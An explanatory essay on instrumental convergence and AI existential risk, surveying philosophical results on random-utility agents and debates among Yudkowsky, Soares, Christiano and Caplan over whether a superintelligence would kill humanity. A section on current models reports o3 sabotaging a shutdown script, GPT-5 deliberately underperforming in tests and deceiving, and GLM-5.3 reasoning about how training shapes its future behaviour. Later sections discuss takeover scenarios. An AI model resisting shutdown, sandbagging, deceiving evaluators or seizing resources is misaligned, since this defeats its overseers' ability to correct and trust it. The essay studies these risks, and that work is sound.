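In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow addresses this question by considering an agent whose desires are drawn at random. Each possible world gets a number for how much the agent wants it. The numbers are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. The worlds are detailed enough to include how the agent reached them, so it can care about that too. Gallow proves that in a single choice between two options with different consequences, the agent is equally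 likely to prefer either, even if the choice is between seizing resources and leaving them alone.

Gallow finds three biases in an agent whose desires are random. One is towards acts that leave less to chance, when the agent has more than two options and its desires follow a normal distribution. Another, which appears in many decisions, is towards keeping its desires. Suppose that keeping them lets the agent choose between two outcomes, while changing them leads to a third, and that the strength of its desire for each outcome is drawn at random from the same distribution. There is then a 2/3 chance that the outcome it likes most is one of the first two.

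The last bias is towards having more choices later. If an agent can take the first of five prizes or wait for the others, the first is its favourite only one time in five, so it usually waits. This bias can work against survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can end a game safely or play Russian roulette. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. The agent leans towards roulette because more choices may follow. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

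Gallow and Yudkowsky mean different things by "most goals", so this result doesn't directly refute Yudkowsky. Gallow's random desires have no pattern, so an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips is no more likely to like one with a million and one. When there are many worlds, almost all such desires are long lists of unrelated numbers that no 1,000-bit program could encode. Yudkowsky counts only compact utility functions that are regular enough to plan for, and a rule like "more paperclips are better" can meet his one-more-joule condition. His way of counting seems closer to how anyone would specify a goal, though neither method predicts which goals training will produce.

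Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a result between these two. He also uses random utilities, but measures power by the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose it. Survival is usually such a position, assuming a living agent could do nothing and get the same outcome as a dead one. Gallow would resist that step, since the agents in his model may care about how an outcome comes about.

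Often neither of two positions gives an agent all the options the other does. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other position lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first position, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will choose. The most important exception is near-absolute power, which nearly every such agent would find attractive unless the drawbacks were large or it already expected to do well without it.

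Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a stronger claim than any of these. Agents might not pursue power even if it would help with most goals, and they might pursue it without disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole.

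The objection works against Bostrom's wording, which moves from "would help" to "is likely to be pursued". Yudkowsky's definition already allows for it, because the best plan has to be best for the whole utility function, including any scruples. But this means he can't establish convergence just by listing the uses of power. He also has to say how common strong scruples are, and the definition leaves that to intuition.

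Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed that if you shuffle the rewards attached to different states, most arrangements favour keeping options open, which suggests that most agents would avoid a dead end like shutdown. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most arrangements favour Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

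### What current models do

Yudkowsky wrote in his article that the AI of 2016 was too weak to show instrumental convergence. Language models have since become far more capable, and Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has argued that their behaviour should make people more optimistic. Models of the GPT-4 generation could explain what an off-switch was and what would happen if someone used it, yet they let people shut them down and followed instructions without seeking power. A critic replied that these models were barely agents and that nobody had expected weak systems to rebel. Barnett predicted that models would remain about as easy to correct over the next few years, even as they became more agentic. The critic doubted that prompting and imperfect training would be enough to ensure this.

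The evidence since then is mixed. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems came first. When they told it that shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade later reported sabotage rates as high as 97% for some models and prompts, but also found that the prompt's wording made a large difference.

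Even on the charitable reading, o3 treated shutdown as an obstacle to its task, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. But o3 complied when the instruction was worded more clearly, which an agent firmly committed to finishing the task would not have done.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal, which is another item on Yudkowsky's list. It was deceptive less often than o3. The goals that the testers wrote into the prompt significantly influenced deceptive behaviour, so the results are better evidence of what a model does when given a strong goal than of which goals it has by default.

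*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) describes the model GLM-5.3 reasoning about its own training. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests for Apollo Research. The model sometimes considered that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test scenarios did not mention training, so it is harder to attribute to the prompt. The goals the model was protecting seemed to be ones it believed its developers wanted, but a model could protect a bad goal in the same way.

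Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for success. They think a general drive to protect goals is a less likely cause. OpenAI has seen such reasoning become so elaborate late in training that its researchers struggled to tell whether a model was treating its situation as a test. Whether a model acts well because it expects a grader to be watching or badly because it predicts that the grader wants that, its behavior is poor evidence of what it would do unobserved.

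## Does it follow that a superintelligence would use the atoms we are made of?

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an AI that works out how proteins fold and, perhaps a week later, has molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom. It could then rearrange the matter of the solar system before anyone had time to react, so it would not need robot armies or blackmail. Yudkowsky ends this scenario, which illustrates how fast an AI could act, by writing that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

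Yudkowsky's point is about opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by using a thing one way instead of another. A paperclip maximizer could use the matter and energy in a living person to make paperclips. In the list of premises he sent to Bryan Caplan in 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that leaving you alive would mean "a number of foregone paperclips". The machine could kill you without bearing you any grudge.

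The atoms themselves matter less than the sentence suggests. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would freeze the Earth without touching anyone. Christiano thinks very fast industrial growth wrecking the climate is a more plausible cause.

The sentence also depends on the AI not loving you, because an AI that did, as MIRI's 2013 version allows, would not take you apart. So instrumental convergence leads to Yudkowsky's conclusion only if the AI does not care about us and has no other reason to leave us alone. The story about nanotechnology also assumes that nobody can stop the AI.

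### Why would it not care about us?

Caplan is a useful critic because he accepts so much of Yudkowsky's argument. In his 2016 reply, he accepted the whole premise about convergence, including the prediction that a paperclip maximizer would hide its thoughts from its programmers until it was nearly certain of winning. He also accepted that AIs are not automatically nice. But he rejected the premise that AI might gain abilities very quickly or build up a huge lead, and thought the economist Robin Hanson had won his debate with Yudkowsky on that subject. He added that he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years. In the ten years since, AI has advanced much faster than that remark suggests.

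Caplan's other complaint has held up better. He asked what creature, group or species is automatically nice, since humanity certainly isn't. He argued that to show the problem is urgent, Yudkowsky needs a different premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found this plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he was no more afraid of those AIs than of the governments.

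Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximizer smarter than us would be harmless, that one would never get much smarter than us, or that nobody would build one except on purpose. Another reader thought Caplan had already conceded the point, because accepting convergence seems to imply that dangerous AIs are easy to make by accident. But that follows only if most of the goals an AI might acquire by accident give no weight to people, and convergence doesn't establish that.

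Nora Belrose and Sasha Cooper, both critics of the orthogonality thesis, also object that a mind indifferent to people could be possible without being likely. Defenders reply that the thesis was only meant to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee concern for people, and that the case for likelihood rests on other premises about human values and training.

One of the two premises about values in MIRI's 2013 list is that human values are complex, in the sense that even an idealised version would take a long computer program to describe. If the description needed 1,000 bits, a goal picked by flipping coins would match it with a probability of less than one in 10^300. Developers instead train models on vast amounts of human writing, which contains far more than 1,000 bits of information about what people care about. Yudkowsky answers that a machine can use this information to predict people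 without wanting what they want. That is fair, but the argument then depends on what training does, and we can't determine that from complexity alone.

The other premise is that value is fragile. If you get nine of the ten digits in Yudkowsky's phone number right, you don't reach someone who is 90% like him. Similarly, an alien species that shared nearly all our values but was much less capable of boredom might spend most of its computing power replaying one perfect experience with slightly different pixel colours. This is a good reason to think that a small error could make the future nearly worthless, but a weaker reason to think that everyone would die, because a mind with nine-tenths of our values might well keep people alive in a future they would find very dull.

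### What does training instil?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that when developers reward a model for certain outputs, the model acquires whatever preferences happened to produce them. Those preferences may only correlate with what the developers intended. The book compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but people ended up with a taste for sweetness, which they can now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that gives them almost no energy. Nobody could have seen the difference between wanting sweetness and wanting energy while sweet food was reliably nourishing.

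They see kindness as another such accident. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, starts from the way you wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Early humans needed to predict one another to tell friends from traitors. Brains are hard to predict, but each person had a similar brain to use as a template. If that guess is right, sympathy began as a side effect of how our ancestors modelled one another, and a machine that predicts people by some other method might never acquire it.

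In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope says he thinks training a model should be compared with the learning a person does in one lifetime, not with evolution. In his view, people like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, so developers should avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want. He also observes that advances in capability have usually worked well with the alignment methods already in use, and he expects this to continue.

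Christiano prefers to compare training to animal breeding rather than to natural selection, because developers, like breeders, can choose what to select for. He argues that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely be friendly and correctable across the range of behaviour we see in people today. He thinks the process might eventually stop working, but if the smartest of the friendly humans ran it carefully, that might happen only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

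Breeding does seem the closer analogy for current models, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence. Breeders select for behaviour they can observe, and a dog can't work out that it is in a breeding programme and act tame until it gets out. Some models already reason about how their actions in training will shape them, as Højmark and Newman found with GLM-5.3. A model could therefore be rated as friendly without being friendly. Whether it would do this depends on what it wanted by the time it could reason in this way, which we can't learn from evolution or dog breeding.

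### Would an indifferent AI leave us some sunlight?

Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to refute the claim that we would be safe even if a superintelligence didn't care about us. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, who call themselves effective accelerationists, say the solar system is so large that such an AI would have no use for Earth.

Yudkowsky begins by calculating how much of the Sun's light reaches Earth. Earth has a radius *r* of about 6.4 million metres and orbits at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres. It blocks a disc of area π*r*² on a sphere of area 4π*d*², so it receives (*r*/2*d*)², or about 4.5 × 10^-10, of the light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a hole for Earth would give up that fraction of its energy. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire,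 who will not send you about $77, the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune, merely because he wouldn't miss it.

Keeping people alive could take far less energy than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of that sunlight. If Bernard Arnault's fortune represented the Sun's total output, this share would be less than a twentieth of a cent, though it covers only what bodies use and not the much larger amount of energy needed to grow food. Yudkowsky thinks the low figure supports his argument. An AI that wanted us alive could keep us alive in a much smaller solar system, so the size of ours adds almost no support to the optimists' argument.

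Several readers disliked the choice of Arnault, who has given something like $100 million to charity. An earlier version used Bill Gates and addressed his donations by saying that he gives money for his own purposes and still won't give it to you. One reader proposed a different comparison. Suppose Arnault seizes your company, which makes $77 a year, and builds it up until it makes $170 billion a year. You ask him to keep paying you $77 a year so that you don't starve. The real Arnault would probably agree, but he would do so out of sympathy or a sense of fairness, and the argument is about an AI that has neither.

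### Could we trade for our lives?

Another hope is that we could trade with a superintelligence for sunlight. This hope often draws on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
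|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both therefore gain if Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, or two buns per hot dog.

The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26. If seizing the land would save it three hours, Ricardo's law gives it no reason to trade instead. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work did not always pay for their hay, and many went to glue factories. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the inhabitants, but the land was often worth more to them than the trade. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could take you apart and build a better trading partner from the pieces.

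This refutes the claim that trade must protect us, but it does not prove that the AI would attack, because conquest also takes effort and can bring losses. One critic in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay asked why an AI would find it easier to disassemble people than to deal with them, when people would fight back. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anyone responded, with almost no effort or losses. The critic granted that even a tiny gain would justify killing us if it took no effort and brought no losses, but doubted that it would be so easy. The sunlight argument therefore depends on the AI having something like the enormous lead that Caplan refused to grant in 2016.

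If many AIs shared power, they might have reason to uphold property rights, because an AI that helped rob humans would weaken the rules that protect it from other AIs. Similarly, people under 80 don't band together to take the savings of everyone older, partly because they would worry about being next. But most people expect to grow old, and no AI expects to become human, so AIs could agree to respect one another's property and still take ours. Even if they didn't take it, people might not keep their wealth for long. Another commenter compared this to giving dogs property rights, and asked how anyone could check that a dog had not been cheated.

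### How little caring would be enough?

Christiano accepts that an AI would lose little by sparing us and argues that this makes our survival more likely. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of the loss from sparing us would come from delay, since keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. Even a very slight preference for or against human survival would therefore outweigh anything the AI could gain from our atoms. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on protecting nature, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

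He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and the more parts they have, the more likely it is that one of them is kind. Yudkowsky starts from a similar picture but argues that at least one part of a messy utility function would always reward more energy. Both could be true of the same AI, which would then take nearly everything and leave us a little.

How much a little kindness would do for people depends on how much energy the AI controls. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, which is only about 1/450 of the sunlight that reaches Earth but more than 400 times what human bodies use. An AI that had only one star and gave people a trillionth of its energy might block Earth's sunlight and keep them in artificial habitats. If it controlled a whole galaxy, a trillionth of its energy would far exceed the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it could leave that sunlight alone.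 One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay was less hopeful, pointing out that providing air and shelter would take a lot of resources once machines were taking the planet apart, and that an AI might care about people but not enough to use those resources on them.

Soares answers that getting an AI to care about humans even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. Most ways of caring a little about something like humans do not leave actual humans alive and well. An AI that enjoyed having people around might build replacements it enjoyed more. One that granted everyone's wishes might ruin all but the most careful wishers. If it tried to give a baby what the baby wanted, it would have to decide whether that included growing up.

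Christiano replies that humans, the one highly intelligent species we have observed, spend more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weaker creatures. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours, could not tell exactly who their relatives were, and used empathy to predict their neighbours. Christiano thinks this list counts against Yudkowsky, because if many separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, a different sort of mind would probably have some accidents of its own. He adds that language models learn by imitating humans and are rewarded for seeming kind. But he grants that evolution produced our kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training models as they grow more intelligent, and could train kindness out if it often got in the way of reward.

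Christiano's argument about confidence is stronger. One kind species is weak evidence, but it is hard to see how a list of accidents could justify near-certainty that a system trained on human writing would have no kindness. Soares's worry about replacements is harder to answer, because a more capable AI would have more ways to satisfy a vague liking for people without preserving the people who already exist. A small amount of caring might also be unwelcome. One commenter asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its preferences to kindness would not devote another trillionth to enjoying power over others.

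Yudkowsky and Soares allow that humans might survive in some stranger ways. Yudkowsky has sometimes mentioned that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell records of our brains to alien trading partners, but he says most people he meets would count the destruction of their bodies as death, whatever happened to the records.

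Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and objects to arguments that it is near 99%. He thinks AIs at war with one another might seize whatever they needed to win. A weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to stop them from interfering, and a strong one might use Earth for something else, such as a giant data centre. He considers each of these more likely than a wholly indifferent AI killing us incidentally for our resources.
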